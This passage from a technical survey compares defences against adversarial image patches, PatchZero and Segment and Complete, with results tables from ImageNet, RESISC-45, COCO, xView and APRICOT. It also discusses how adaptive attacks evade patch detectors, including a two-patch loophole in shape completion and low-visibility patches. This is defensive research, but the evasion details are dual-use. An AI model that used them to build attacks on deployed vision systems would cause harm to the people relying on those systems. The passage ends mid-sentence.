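For ImageNet, Xu and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 classifier on the 50,000 validation images. Rectangular patches covered 2% of each image at a random position. Besides masked PGD, they ran masked AutoPGD, which adjusts its own step size and has a refined loss function. They also ran a masked version of the Carlini-Wagner attack, which was designed for whole images and searches for a small change that fools the classifier. The table gives the classifier's accuracy in percent.

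| | Clean | Masked PGD | Masked AutoPGD | Masked Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 81.62 | 14.35 | 9.40 | 49.57 |
| Perfect mask | 81.60 | 81.42 | 81.34 | 81.37 |
| PatchCleanser, downstream-only attack | 80.54 | 64.30 | 63.57 | 73.12 |
| PatchZero, downstream-only attack | 81.47 | 75.60 | 76.80 | 74.24 |
| PatchZero, adaptive attack | 81.48 | 55.46 | 70.02 | not reported |

Against masked PGD patches, a perfect mask would raise accuracy by 67 points. PatchZero raises it by 61 points, to 75.60%, when the attacker ignores the detector, and by 41 points, to 55.46%, when the attack also uses the detector's gradients. Clean accuracy stays within 0.2 points of the undefended classifier's.

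The adaptive version of AutoPGD did less damage, leaving 70.02% accuracy, even though AutoPGD is the more damaging attack when there is no defence. One possible reason is that Xu and colleagues let masked PGD move a pixel across the whole range from 0 to 1 but limited AutoPGD to changes of at most 0.3. Someone who prints a patch faces no such limit, so the 55.46% under masked PGD is the more relevant figure. It is also an upper bound, because counting the most damaging attack for each image, as Athalye and colleagues recommend, could only lower it.

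PatchCleanser, a certified defence that covers parts of the image in turn without looking for the patch, scored 64.30% on masked PGD patches. PatchZero scored 11 points higher than that in the downstream-only test and 9 points lower under adaptive attack. PatchCleanser faced only the weaker, downstream-only attack, so these results don't show which defence is better against an informed attacker. Xu and colleagues write that PatchZero's lead grows under adaptive attacks, but they report no adaptive results for any rival on ImageNet. They considered PatchCleanser difficult to attack adaptively.

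### Remote-sensing images and the uncovered pixels

The second classification test used a DenseNet-121 classifier on RESISC-45, a set of 31,500 remote-sensing images in 45 scene classes. The images are 256 by 256 pixels, and square patches covered 9% of each. Accuracy is again in percent.

| | Clean | Masked PGD | Masked AutoPGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 92.9 | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| Perfect mask | 92.9 | 87.8 | 87.2 |
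| JPEG compression | 91.0 | 4.1 | 1.7 |
| Adversarial training | 83.9 | 71.8 | 67.2 |
| PatchZero, downstream-only attack | 92.9 | 87.5 | 85.0 |
| PatchZero, adaptive attack | 92.9 | 81.2 | 76.4 |

Adversarial training, the robust training introduced earlier, retrains the classifier and puts no detector in front of it, so an attack that uses the classifier's gradients already targets the whole system. Its 71.8% can therefore be compared fairly with PatchZero's 81.2% under adaptive attack. PatchZero also avoids the nine-point loss of clean accuracy that comes with adversarial training.

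Making the masked PGD attack adaptive lowers PatchZero's accuracy by 6 points on RESISC-45, compared with 20 on ImageNet. Xu and colleagues think the likely cause is the much greater variety of ImageNet pictures. But the RESISC-45 patches were also more than four times as large relative to the image, and the classifier was different, so the experiment cannot separate these explanations. AutoPGD was the more damaging adaptive attack on RESISC-45 despite its tighter limit on pixel changes, so that limit cannot fully explain its weakness on ImageNet.

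On RESISC-45, Xu and colleagues also measured how well the detector finds individual patch pixels. With masked AutoPGD patches, recall was 99.8% for downstream-only attacks and 98.8% for adaptive ones, while precision was 99.1% for both. In a 256 by 256 image, a 9% patch has about 5,900 pixels, roughly a 77 by 77 square. The detector therefore misses about 12 patch pixels at 99.8% recall and about 70 at 98.8%, which is less than a quarter of the 304 pixels along the square's edge. The classifier's accuracy still fell from 85.0% under downstream-only attacks to 76.4% under adaptive ones, when a perfect mask would have given 87.2%.

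Xu and colleagues connect the two changes by saying that uncovered pixels, especially those at the border, can affect accuracy. They did not test this by varying only the number of uncovered pixels, so it is their interpretation of the results. An average of 70 could also arise if the detector covered most patches completely and missed a few altogether.

That alternative is unlikely if both sets of figures come from the same images. If all the uncovered pixels belonged to patches that the detector missed entirely, 1.2% of images would contain a missed patch, and accuracy could fall at most 1.2 points below the level for a perfect mask. It fell 10.8 points, so at least one image in ten failed where a perfect mask would have succeeded. Even if those images contained every uncovered pixel in the test, they would have an average of about 660 each, or 11% of the patch. In many images, then, leaving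 a tenth of the patch or less uncovered seems to be enough to change the label.

The number of patch pixels left uncovered may be below 70. At 99.1% precision, the detector marked only about 50 pixels outside the patch. Enlarging an exact mask by one pixel on every side would add 312 outside pixels and lower precision to 95%. The published figures therefore probably describe the mask before enlargement, and the enlargement would have covered some of the 70 missed pixels.

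On clean images the detector wrongly marks about 5 pixels in a million, or one pixel for every three RESISC-45 images, which is why clean accuracy does not change.

### Training on one attack and testing on another

Xu and colleagues also trained three detectors on ImageNet, each with patches from a single attack, and tested each detector on all three attacks. All the attacks were downstream-only. The table gives classifier accuracy in percent.

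| Detector trained on | Masked PGD | Masked AutoPGD | Masked Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked PGD | 81.07 | 80.18 | 71.67 |
| Masked AutoPGD | 81.07 | 81.13 | 66.97 |
| Masked Carlini-Wagner | 80.71 | 80.72 | 77.41 |

On PGD and AutoPGD patches, every detector brings the classifier's accuracy within 1.2 points of what a perfect mask would give. On Carlini-Wagner patches, which are harder, accuracy is 66.97% with the detector trained on AutoPGD and 77.41% with the one trained on Carlini-Wagner patches. These figures overstate how much both detectors help, because the classifier reaches 49.57% under this attack with no defense. A perfect mask would add 31.8 points to that. The AutoPGD detector adds 17.4 points, or 55% of the possible gain, and the Carlini-Wagner detector adds 27.8, or 88%.

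In the opposite direction, the detector trained on Carlini-Wagner patches handles the other two attacks nearly as well as the detectors trained on those attacks. Xu and colleagues suggest that PGD and AutoPGD patches have high pixel values and patterns that stand out more from natural images, so a detector that can find subtle patches will also find conspicuous ones. Metzen and colleagues saw the same asymmetry with changes spread over the whole image.

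The explanation is plausible but incomplete. If this experiment used the same settings as the main one, AutoPGD could change each pixel by at most 0.3, while PGD could change it by any amount. If the size of the change were all that mattered, a detector trained on AutoPGD should have handled subtle patches better than one trained on PGD. It did worse, at 66.97% against 71.67%, so some other property of the patterns must matter too.

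Training on all three attacks together did not solve the problem. In the earlier version of their paper, Xu and colleagues report that a jointly trained detector reached 80.74% on PGD patches and 80.92% on AutoPGD patches, but only 71.01% on Carlini-Wagner patches, three points below the 74.24% in the main ImageNet results and six below the best figure in the transfer table. The detector may have learned less from the subtle patches because it was also trained on conspicuous ones.

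The two versions of the paper differ on how the detectors behind the main results were trained, which affects the estimate of how much the second training stage lowers accuracy on ordinary patches. The transfer table gives 81.07% for a detector trained and tested on downstream-only PGD patches, whereas the main results give 75.60%. In the published version, Xu and colleagues explain that the main results came from detectors trained on adaptive attacks. If so, learning to resist adaptive patches lowered accuracy on ordinary ones by about five points. In the earlier version, the 75.60% instead comes from training under the downstream-only setting, separately for each attack. The clean accuracies of the two PatchZero rows in the main results, 81.47% and 81.48%, suggest two different detectors, because a single detector would normally give the same answers on the same clean images. In that case,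 the fall from 75.60% to 55.46% reflects a change of detector as well as a change of attack.

The transfer table provides only narrow evidence about unseen attacks, because the three gradient methods are very similar, they fill patches of the same size, and none of them targets the detector. Xu and colleagues do not test, for example, whether a detector hardened against adaptive PGD would withstand an adaptive Carlini-Wagner attack. The table shows that a detector can transfer between closely related methods, but that even among these, a change of method can lower performance by ten points.

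### Other shapes and other tasks

The detector labels pixels instead of fitting a box, so a patch's shape should not matter much. Xu and colleagues tested this on the object detector Faster R-CNN, training the patch detector on square patches and testing it on a dataset with diamonds, octagons and rectangles. Masked PGD lowered the undefended mAP from 27.33 to 0. With PatchZero, the mAP under attack was 20.67. They report no results for individual shapes or for squares on the same images, so it is unclear how much of the remaining loss is due to shape.

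A second object-detection test used the same object detector on PASCAL VOC photographs, with patches of 120 by 120 pixels. The attack cut AP from 49.2 to 6.5. PatchZero restored it to 41.5 against downstream-only patches and 35.1 against adaptive ones, while a perfect mask gave 43.0. In this test, the attack could change pixel values by at most 0.3, a limit that a printed patch would not have.

The video experiment attacked a classifier of human actions on 202 clips. Adaptive AutoPGD patches covering 10% of the frame reduced accuracy from 94.55% to zero without a defence and to 76.24% with PatchZero. With a perfect mask, accuracy was 93.07%. Each clip accounts for about half a percentage point, so small differences mean little.

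### Speed

A learned detector is fast because it runs once per image. On a single Nvidia 2080Ti graphics card, Xu and colleagues classified all 50,000 ImageNet validation images in 8 minutes without a defence and 12 minutes with PatchZero, a difference of about 5 milliseconds per image. PatchZero also raises memory use from 1.96 to 3.33 gigabytes and the total number of weights from 25.5 million to 72.2 million, so the detector is almost twice the size of the classifier it protects.

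PatchCleanser took 758 minutes on the same pictures, about 60 times as long. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) attributes the delay to PatchCleanser's two rounds of masking. If n masks are enough to cover every possible patch position, PatchCleanser also tries them in pairs, so it may have to run the classifier on the order of n² times. With 30 masks, that is about 900 runs. Lyu and colleagues propose a certified defence with a single round, in which the number of runs grows only in proportion to n. Both certified methods use the extra computation to provide a proof of robustness, which holds if the patch is no larger than the defender assumed. PatchZero doesn't require an assumption about patch size, but it provides no proof.

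### How PatchZero fails

Xu and colleagues give an example of each of the three failures described earlier: a patch that blends into the background, pixels that leak past the mask, and an object hidden by the patch. The leak makes the video classifier confuse tai chi with playing with a yo-yo, and the hidden object makes it confuse blow-drying hair with a haircut. Enlarging the mask reduces leaks but doesn't help when the detector misses the patch, and no mask can restore what the patch hides.

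The PatchZero paper does not count how often each failure occurs, but its classification results give a rough idea. With masked PGD patches, even a perfect mask loses 0.2 points of accuracy on ImageNet and 5 on RESISC-45. Under adaptive attack, PatchZero's imperfect masks lose a further 26 points on ImageNet and 7 on RESISC-45.

The patch that blended into its background did so by chance. *IAP* (2025) shows in tests on ImageNet classification that an attacker can also make a patch blend in deliberately. Its attack starts from the pixels already in the picture, chooses a place where changes are hard to notice, and penalises visible differences. It also changes a pixel's three colour channels by the same average gradient, to preserve the base colour. In a study, 28 participants picked out only 4.2% of the resulting images as altered, compared with 94.5% for masked PGD with a limit of 16/255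 on each pixel.

The defences in that test included Segment and Complete, the trained patch segmenter of Liu and colleagues, in front of a ResNet-50. Four older attacks caused the defended classifier to label between 2.7% and 11.6% of images "toaster". The low-visibility patch succeeded on 100%, although the attack was not designed to evade the segmenter. The patches covered 14% of the image, far more than the 2% in PatchZero's ImageNet test, and the attack becomes less effective as patches shrink. Still, the segmenter limited masked PGD patches to 11.6% success but failed completely against the low-visibility patch, which also comes from a gradient method. This drop in protection is much larger than any in PatchZero's transfer table.

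Two other tests of trained detectors also gave less favourable results. Kumar and Agarwal trained detectors on one patch at a time and found them much less accurate on patches they had not been trained on. In object detection, Zheng and colleagues found that several trained detectors recovered little of the accuracy lost to naturalistic patches. None of these three tests included PatchZero.

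## Segment and Complete: training the detector against itself and filling in the patch shape

PatchZero's main weakness was that its mask could miss part of a patch, and leaving a tenth of the patch uncovered seemed to be enough to change the classifier's answer. Liu and colleagues built Segment and Complete to protect object detectors. To deal with incomplete masks, it trains its patch detector on patches optimised to fool that detector, then extends the resulting mask to the patch's probable full outline.

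A small patch can disturb an object detector's output for objects elsewhere in the image, because the detector uses an object's surroundings as evidence and each value in its deeper layers depends on a large part of the picture. Liu and colleagues mainly protect Faster R-CNN, which first proposes boxes that might contain an object, then labels each box and adjusts its edges. Each step has one loss for the label and one for the box's position, and the attacker maximises the sum of all four. The resulting patches hide real objects and make the model report objects that don't exist.

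### Two rounds of training

The patch detector is a patch segmenter with the U-Net design, which other researchers had developed for medical images. For the first round of training, Liu and colleagues made 55,000 attack images per dataset by running PGD against the object detector alone, with patches of 100 by 100 pixels. They trained on 50,000 of these and kept 5,000 for validation. If θ stands for the segmenter's weights, M for the true patch mask and L for the pixel-by-pixel cross-entropy described earlier, summed over the image, the first round looks for the θ that minimises

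Σ L(d_θ(x_adv), M)

where the sum runs over the attack images x_adv. During training, the program swaps each attack image for its clean original 30% of the time. This round took about three hours on one graphics card.

Liu and colleagues call the second round self adversarial training. The program takes a photograph x, picks a position l, and runs PGD to find the patch on which the current segmenter does worst:

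P* = arg maxₚ L(d_θ(A(x, l, P)), M)

As before, A pastes patch P into x at position l. The program then changes the weights to minimise a weighted average of the loss on clean images, whose correct mask is empty, and the loss on these new patches:

λ · E[ L(d_θ(x), 0) ] + (1 − λ) · E[ L(d_θ(A(x, l, P*)), M) ]

E averages over images and positions, and λ is 0.3. The patch can raise L by lowering the segmenter's predicted patch probabilities on its own pixels. Lowering a pixel's probability from 0.97 to 0.10 raises its loss from 0.03 to 2.3. The patch can also raise L by making the segmenter mark clean pixels as part of the patch, because the loss counts both kinds of error.

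Self adversarial training can use any collection of unlabelled photographs, because the only right answer it needs is the location of the patch, which is known because the program put the patch there. An ordinary attack on an object detector needs the class and position of every object in the picture, because it works by pushing the model away from the right answers. The program also never has to run the object detector, which appears in neither formula, and the segmenter is a much smaller network. One pass through COCO, a large set of everyday photographs, took about eight hours on ten graphics cards with 200 attack steps per patch. When Liu and colleagues tried adversarial training on Faster R-CNN itself, each pass took 32 hours on the same machine with only 30 steps per patch.

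PatchZero's second stage instead runs the attack through both networks, so it needs the classifier and the correct labels. Self adversarial training optimizes patches only to evade the segmenter, without requiring them to harm the downstream model. This makes them harder to find, but they may look different from patches that must also do damage. Liu and colleagues say the aim is to find any "patch-like" area. They mention that training could instead continue with patches made against the object detector, but report no comparison.

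### Completing the shape

Even a well-trained segmenter may miss part of a patch, especially when the attacker targets the segmenter too. If the defender knows that patches are square, they can still estimate the location of the whole square from a partial mask.

Suppose first that the defender also knows the patch's side length, s. Shape completion considers every possible s by s square in the image and compares it with the segmenter's mask. The measure is the Hamming distance, d_H, which is the number of pixels that one mask marks and the other does not. A candidate square Q qualifies if

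d_H(M̂, Q) / s² ≤ γ

where M̂ is the segmenter's mask and γ is a fraction that the defender chooses. The final mask covers every pixel of every qualifying square.

If the segmenter perfectly marks a patch of 100 by 100 pixels and γ is 0.2, a candidate square shifted 10 pixels to the right just qualifies. It leaves out 1,000 marked pixels on one side and includes 1,000 unmarked ones on the other, so its distance is 2,000, exactly a fifth of 10,000. Squares shifted up to 10 pixels left or right all qualify, so the mask that covers them is 120 pixels wide. Vertical shifts make it 120 pixels tall as well, but its corners are trimmed because a diagonal shift can be at most 5 pixels each way. The mask covers about 14,200 pixels, 42% more than the patch.

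The final mask covers every qualifying square because the defender cannot tell whether the segmenter's mask is exact, and any of those squares might be the real patch. If the attacker had hidden a strip 10 pixels wide along one edge of the patch from the segmenter, its mask would differ from the true square by 1,000 pixels, or 0.1 of the square's area, and the final mask would still cover the whole patch. Liu and colleagues prove that whenever the segmenter's mask is within γ of the true one, the true square qualifies, so the final mask includes it. They also show that no smaller mask could give the same guarantee.

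The guarantee requires the patch to be a square of the expected size and the segmenter to be nearly right. If the segmenter misses the patch completely, its mask is empty, and the distance to the true square is s²/s² = 1. The defender can't set γ as high as 1, because then every square in a clean image would qualify and the cover would black out all of it. A complete miss therefore always falls outside the guarantee. Segment and Complete is not a certified defence, because nothing limits how far an attacker can push the segmenter's output from the true mask.

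Checking every square pixel by pixel would be slow, so Liu and colleagues rewrite the distance as

d_H(M̂, Q) = s² + (all marked pixels) − 2 · (marked pixels inside Q)

Segment and Complete builds a table that stores, for each position, the number of marked pixels above and to the left of it. Four entries from the table give the count inside any square, so the total work grows only in proportion to the number of pixels in the image.

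The rewritten formula also shows that the test can fail when an image contains more than one patch. A square qualifies when the marked pixels inside it outnumber those outside it by at least (1 − γ) · s², so marks anywhere else in the image count against it. Suppose an attacker places two patches of 100 by 100 pixels far apart, and the segmenter marks both perfectly. For the square over either patch, the 10,000 marked pixels inside and the 10,000 outside cancel, so the square fails for any γ below 1. Liu and colleagues put only one patch in each image. They do propose adding the segmenter's own mask to the cover when the patch's shape is unknown, which would also solve this problem.

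In practice the defender knows neither the size nor the best γ. For the size, Liu and colleagues combine the covers for several side lengths, from 25 to 125 pixels on COCO and from 25 to 100 on xView, a set of overhead images. For γ, they start low and raise it until some square qualifies:

γₜ = 1 − 0.9 · 0.7^(t−1),  t = 1, …, 15

The values run 0.1, 0.37, 0.56, 0.69 and so on up to 0.994. If nothing qualifies at 0.994, the system treats the image as clean. At that last step, a 2 by 2 block of marked pixels is enough to black out a 48 by 48 pixel square if the segmenter has marked nothing else. The system therefore responds to very faint traces of a patch, and its accuracy on clean images depends on the segmenter making almost no false marks.

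Stopping at the first match weakens the guarantee. If the segmenter finds only one quarter of a 100 by 100 patch, a 50 by 50 block in a corner, the full square is at a distance of 0.75 and would qualify at the fifth step, when γ reaches 0.78. But the 50 by 50 square over the marked corner fits perfectly and qualifies at the first step, so the search ends there and leaves nearly three quarters of the patch exposed. With this search, the guarantee is certain only for masks within 0.1 of the truth. Beyond that, it holds only if no other square qualifies earlier.

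The search settings also affect the results. Liu and colleagues tried 48 combinations on 200 xView validation images. Under attack with 100 by 100 patches, mAP ranged from 12.1 to 17.9, while clean mAP hardly changed.

### What each part adds

To measure the parts separately, Liu and colleagues attacked three versions of the system on 1,000 test images from each dataset. Every attack is adaptive and takes the shape completion into account in versions that have it. The table gives mAP in percent by patch size. A detection counts as correct if the area its box shares with the true box is at least half the area the two boxes cover together. Without an attack, mAP is 49.0 on COCO and 27.2 on xView.

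| | COCO, 75×75 | COCO, 100×100 | COCO, 125×125 | xView, 50×50 | xView, 75×75 | xView, 100×100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 19.8 | 14.4 | 9.9 | 8.4 | 7.1 | 5.3 |
| Segmenter trained on pre-made attacks | 23.3 | 18.7 | 13.1 | 16.8 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| With self adversarial training | 41.5 | 40.5 | 36.6 | 20.6 | 17.6 | 15.4 |
| With shape completion as well | 43.6 | 44.0 | 39.2 | 24.4 | 23.0 | 22.1 |

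On COCO, 100 by 100 patches lower the undefended model's score by 34.6 points. A segmenter trained on 50,000 ready-made attack images recovers only 4.3 of those points against an attacker who knows it is there. Self adversarial training, which trains the segmenter on patches aimed at the segmenter itself, recovers another 21.8, and shape completion recovers 3.5 more, leaving a loss of 5.0. Self adversarial training therefore provides about three quarters of the protection.

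Liu and colleagues call the first segmenter's robustness good because it matches or beats the other defences they tested, and they credit the natural robustness of segmentation networks. But the adaptive attack had reduced those other defences to between 15.9 and 18.6 on COCO, so matching them is weak evidence of robustness. They don't report how the first segmenter does when the attacker ignores it, though it would presumably do much better.

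The pattern is different on xView. Of the 21.9 points lost to 100 by 100 patches, the first round recovers 5.8, self adversarial training 4.3 and shape completion 6.7. Shape completion can help only when the segmenter has found part of the patch, so its larger contribution on xView suggests that many failures there came from incomplete masks. On COCO, the first segmenter may have missed patches entirely. But the experiment always adds the parts in the same order, so it does not show what shape completion would achieve without self adversarial training.

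Xu and colleagues tested PatchZero with a perfect mask, but Liu and colleagues did not do this for their system, so it is hard to say what causes the last five points of loss on COCO. They describe three kinds of failure. The system can miss the patch completely, though they say this is very rare. Sometimes the patch covers an object, and sometimes the black square left by the removal looks like an object. In one example, Faster R-CNN labels the square a TV, and black blocks also resemble traffic lights and suitcases, two other COCO classes. Liu and colleagues suggest retraining the object detector on pictures with random black blocks, but that would lose the convenience of leaving the downstream model unchanged.

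### How strong was the adaptive attack?

Liu and colleagues compared their system with four other defences: JPEG compression and spatial smoothing, which both blur fine detail; local gradient smoothing, the rule-based method of Naseer and colleagues; and adversarial training of the object detector. They attacked the first three adaptively with BPDA, assuming that each leaves the image roughly unchanged. The table shows mAP in percent with 100 by 100 patches.

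| | COCO, clean | COCO, downstream-only | COCO, adaptive | xView, clean | xView, downstream-only | xView, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 49.0 | 14.4 | 14.4 | 27.2 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Adversarial training | 40.2 | 18.6 | 18.6 | 22.2 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| JPEG compression | 45.6 | 37.2 | 18.0 | 23.3 | 15.9 | 8.3 |
| Spatial smoothing | 46.0 | 38.1 | 17.5 | 21.8 | 12.4 | 6.5 |
| Local gradient smoothing | 42.7 | 35.2 | 15.9 | 19.1 | 9.8 | 5.4 |
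| Segment and Complete | 49.0 | 45.0 | 44.0 | 27.2 | 23.2 | 22.1 |

When the attacker ignores the defence, JPEG compression and spatial smoothing score only 7 or 8 points below Segment and Complete on COCO. An adaptive attack lowers both scores by about 20 points, leaving them barely better than with no defence. Adversarial training does poorly throughout, though Liu and colleagues could run only ten passes through the training data and say that longer training might have helped.

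Segment and Complete loses only one point on either dataset when the attack becomes adaptive. That could mean that the system is very robust or that the attack was weak. An attack on this system has to get through several steps that have no useful gradient: the threshold on the segmenter's output, the two shape-completion thresholds for whether a square qualifies and whether any qualifying square covers a given pixel, and the search over γ.

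Liu and colleagues tried three ways around the obstacles. The simplest used the straight-through estimator at every threshold and computed no gradient for the search. Another also passed gradients through the search. The last replaced the third threshold with a smooth function in both the forward and backward passes. On 200 xView images, the simplest attack was usually the most damaging, and neither alternative did substantially better in any of the 48 settings. The poor result for the smooth replacement is consistent with Athalye and colleagues' finding that attacks got weaker when they changed the forward pass.

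When shape completion was added, the attacks produced patches with more structured noise instead of noise spread over the whole square. Liu and colleagues read this as an attempt to fool the completion step. But all three attacks maximise the object detector's loss and differ only in how they get gradients through the completion and the search. None adds a separate reward for evading the segmenter, as Metzen and colleagues did when attacking their own detector. The tests also use the same optimiser as self adversarial training, with the same 200 steps of 0.01. As with PatchZero, the segmenter was tested against the kind of attack it was trained on, so a different attack might do more damage. The 44.0 on COCO is therefore best read as an upper limit on the system's performance against an informed attacker.

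### New shapes, fainter patches and other attack methods

Liu and colleagues ran several tests on patches that differ from the training examples, all with adaptive attacks. To test new shapes, they used circles, rectangles, ellipses, diamonds and triangles with the same number of pixels. The segmenter was trained only on squares, and the completion step looks only for squares, but they report strong robustness against all five shapes. To allow for the mismatch, they added the segmenter's own mask to the completed one. The combined mask was often larger than the patch because the completed mask was built from squares. This test changed only the outline of the patches, which came from the same PGD attack as the training examples, so their texture was probably similar.

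Patch size changed even less. The segmenter's first round of training used patches of 100 by 100 pixels, so other sizes were new to it at that stage, but shape completion tries every side length used in the tests. A size it doesn't try, such as 90 by 90 pixels, would have been a fairer test of the guarantee. The system also seems to do slightly better on the size it was trained on. Larger patches normally do more damage, yet on COCO the defended mAP under adaptive PGD is 44.0 with 100 by 100 patches and 43.6 with 75 by 75. That difference is within the variation between runs, but the momentum attack shows the same reversal, with 43.5 and 42.2.

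Fainter patches challenge the defence more directly, because an attacker could give up some strength to avoid being noticed. On xView, Liu and colleagues lowered the largest permitted change per pixel in steps from 1.0 to 0.1. The defence became less effective as the patches faded, but still did significantly better than no defence. They point out that a defender could train on fainter patches too. The problem may be more serious than this test suggests, because *IAP*, the low-visibility attack described earlier, defeated the same defence on every image when the downstream model was a classifier.

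Liu and colleagues tested Segment and Complete on two attack methods it was not trained on, DPatch and the momentum attack MIM. The table compares mAP, in percent, under these attacks and under PGD, the training method, with patches of 100 by 100 pixels.

| | COCO, no defence | COCO, defended | xView, no defence | xView, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 14.4 | 44.0 | 5.3 | 22.1 |
| MIM | 14.2 | 43.5 | 6.5 | 22.1 |
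| DPatch | 29.1 | 44.1 | 11.1 | 21.8 |

The defended scores hardly vary, so the segmenter isn't tied to one optimiser. But neither new method is a harder test than PGD, since MIM does about as much damage to the undefended model and DPatch does much less. Liu and colleagues found that the methods produce patches of different styles, with PGD's the least visible. Training on PGD patches may have helped, because in PatchZero's tests the detectors trained on subtle patches also handled conspicuous ones well. None of these methods tries to make a patch look like an ordinary picture. Zheng and colleagues later tested this defence on patches that do, and also retrained it on a wider range of patches.

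Liu and colleagues put the same segmenter, without retraining, in front of another object detector, SSD, and it still prevented most of the damage. SSD scores 44.5 on clean COCO images, and MIM patches of 100 by 100 pixels cut this to 10.4 without the defence and 38.5 with it. The segmenter probably transfers partly because self adversarial training never involves an object detector, although the patches for the first round came from attacks on Faster R-CNN.

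### Printed patches

For the digital tests, Liu and colleagues pasted patches into image files. For a physical test, they used *APRICOT* (Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2019), a dataset of 1,011 phone photographs of printed patches in public places. Twenty volunteers took the photographs at various distances and angles and in different light. A patch usually fills about 2% of the picture.

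There are 60 patches, one for every combination of three object detectors, ten target classes and two shapes, circle and square. Each is meant to make the object detector report an object that isn't there, such as an apple or a person. To make the patches work after printing, Braunegg and colleagues optimised them over many backgrounds, sizes and rotations, much as Brown and colleagues had done for the toaster sticker.

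The annotations in MITRE's *APRICOT* give only a rectangular box around each patch, which is too coarse for training a segmenter on circles and tilted squares. Liu and colleagues therefore had three annotators outline every patch by hand, and released the outlines as APRICOT-Mask. They trained a new, larger segmenter on photographs from APRICOT's test set (873 photographs of 54 patches) and tested it on the development set (138 photographs of the other six patches).

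An attack counts as successful if the object detector reports the attacker's chosen class, with confidence above 0.30, in a box that overlaps the patch at least slightly. Attacks succeeded in 7.97% of the photographs with no defence and in 2.17% with Segment and Complete. The rate was 5.07% with local gradient smoothing, 7.25% with spatial smoothing, 7.97% with JPEG compression and 8.7% with adversarial training.

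There were only 138 photographs, so these percentages correspond to very few pictures. Segment and Complete reduced the number of successful attacks from 11 to 3, and local gradient smoothing, which needs no training, reduced it to 7. The ranking is plausible, but replacing a few of the photographs could change it.

The attack was also weak, because the patches were made for other versions of the object detectors and none was designed to evade a segmenter. Counting only the intended class also leaves out most of the errors that the patches cause. In tests by Braunegg and colleagues, patches made Faster R-CNN report the intended class in 11% of the photographs but report some object on the patch in 38%. These other false detections matter too, because a car could brake for a nonexistent object of any class, but Liu and colleagues do not give a figure for them.

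The six test patches had new patterns, and different volunteers photographed them, but they otherwise closely resembled the training examples. They were generated with the same method and the same three object detectors, had the same target classes and shapes, and came from the same printer.

A control experiment by Braunegg and colleagues raises further doubt about what success on these photographs means. They trained Faster R-CNN to find patches pasted into digital images, then tested it on the real photographs. One version was trained on adversarial patches and another on patches of random noise, which do not fool models. When the network also learned to recognise ordinary objects, the two versions scored almost the same, with an AP of 94.3 for the best adversarial training set and 93.6 for noise. When it learned only patches, the adversarial examples helped much more, with an AP of 73.9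 against 47.8 for noise.

Braunegg and colleagues conclude that shape, colour and strong texture are enough to detect these patches. The false alarms support this, since most were colourful, highly textured objects. Printed patches may be especially easy to find, because a pattern that has to work after printing, at a distance and in poor light is usually bold. A detector can therefore do very well on this dataset without learning anything specific to adversarial patterns.

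An attacker who can do without those cues could then evade it easily. Braunegg and colleagues expected that attackers could escape their detectors by matching a patch's colours and textures to natural scenes. In *Constraining the Attack Space of Machine Learning Models with Distribution Clamping Preprocessing*, Feng, Jha and Prakash (2022) saw something similar with their defence for object detectors, which looks for dense texture and for many bright colours close together. The most damaging attack they tried against it used a greyscale patch divided by a white cross, which has no bright colours and breaks up the texture. On simulated driving scenes, mAP was 38.00 under that attack, compared with 44.33 under patches made without regard to the defence.

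## Detectors trained on one patch and tested on nine others

The experiments with printed patches left it unclear how much a detector learns about adversarial patches in general and how much about the look of its training examples. Kumar and Agarwal tested this by training each detector on a single patch and testing it on nine others. These detectors give only a yes-or-no answer and do not locate the patch.

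### The patches and the detectors

The ten patches come from *ImageNet-Patch*, a set made by Pintor and colleagues. Each patch targets a different class, such as banana, sock or electric guitar, and measures 50 by 50 pixels, about 5% of a 224 by 224 image. The optimisation averages over positions and rotations, as it did for the toaster sticker, and sums the loss over three networks (AlexNet, ResNet18 and SqueezeNet) so that each patch works against all three.

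Kumar and Agarwal pasted each patch onto 2,000 ImageNet photographs and 2,000 COCO photographs, and used another 2,000 from each collection as clean images. With the 60/40 split described earlier, they trained each detector on 1,200 clean photographs and 1,200 with the same patch.

In each detector, an existing image network, either VGG16 or the transformer ViT, turns the picture x into a list of numbers φ(x), called features. A simple classifier then decides from the features whether the picture contains a patch. Kumar and Agarwal chose simple classifiers because earlier work had found them less sensitive than neural networks to noisy changes in an image. They left all settings at the defaults of the scikit-learn software library.

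Two of these classifiers matter most for the results. The first is linear. It gives every feature a weight and answers "patched" if

w · φ(x) + b > 0

where w is the list of weights and b is a constant. Kumar and Agarwal call it SGD, after stochastic gradient descent, the procedure that sets the weights. The second, AdaBoost, combines a series of yes-or-no tests. At the default settings there are at most 50 tests, and each compares a single feature with a threshold.

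### Accuracy on seen and unseen patches

When the test images had the same patch as the training images, AdaBoost on VGG16 features was right on 99.3% of COCO images and 99.0% of ImageNet images. The linear classifier reached about 98% with VGG16 features and 97% with ViT features. Kumar and Agarwal themselves warn that such figures can create "a false sense of security".

The next table gives accuracy in percent on the nine patches left out of training. Each average covers ten detectors, one per training patch, and the range runs from the worst training patch to the best. Logistic regression is another linear classifier, trained with a different loss.

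| | COCO, average | COCO, range | ImageNet, average | ImageNet, range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, SGD | 79.9 | 73–86 | 76.9 | 73–84 |
| ViT, logistic regression | 73.3 | 67–83 | 71.5 | 64–83 |
| VGG16, SGD | 71.2 | 59–80 | 69.3 | 57–74 |
| VGG16, logistic regression | 65.3 | 57–71 | 64.0 | 55–71 |

How bad these numbers are depends on what guessing would score. Each collection's test set has 800 clean images and 800 images per patch. If Kumar and Agarwal scored each unseen patch separately against the clean images, guessing would score 50%. If they pooled all nine patches, 7,200 of the 8,000 test images would be patched, and a detector that labeled every image "patched" would score 90%, higher than any result in the table.

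Separate scoring is much more likely, because Kumar and Agarwal report a standard deviation with every average, which requires a score for each patch. Their results for AdvPatchXAI, an earlier detector tested on the same ten patches, also fit separate scoring. *Supplementary Material for A Unified, Resilient, and Explainable Adversarial Patch Detector* (Kumar and Agarwal, 2025) reports that AdvPatchXAI averaged 50.2% in one test with noisy images, with a standard deviation of only 0.6. A detector that gives nearly every image the same answer would produce that result under separate scoring, but would score near 10% or 90% under pooling.

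With a floor of 50%, the best combination on ImageNet is a little over halfway between guessing and perfection. The share of unseen patches it catches can be estimated too. Accuracy is the average of two rates, the share of clean images it passes (c) and the share of patched images it catches (r):

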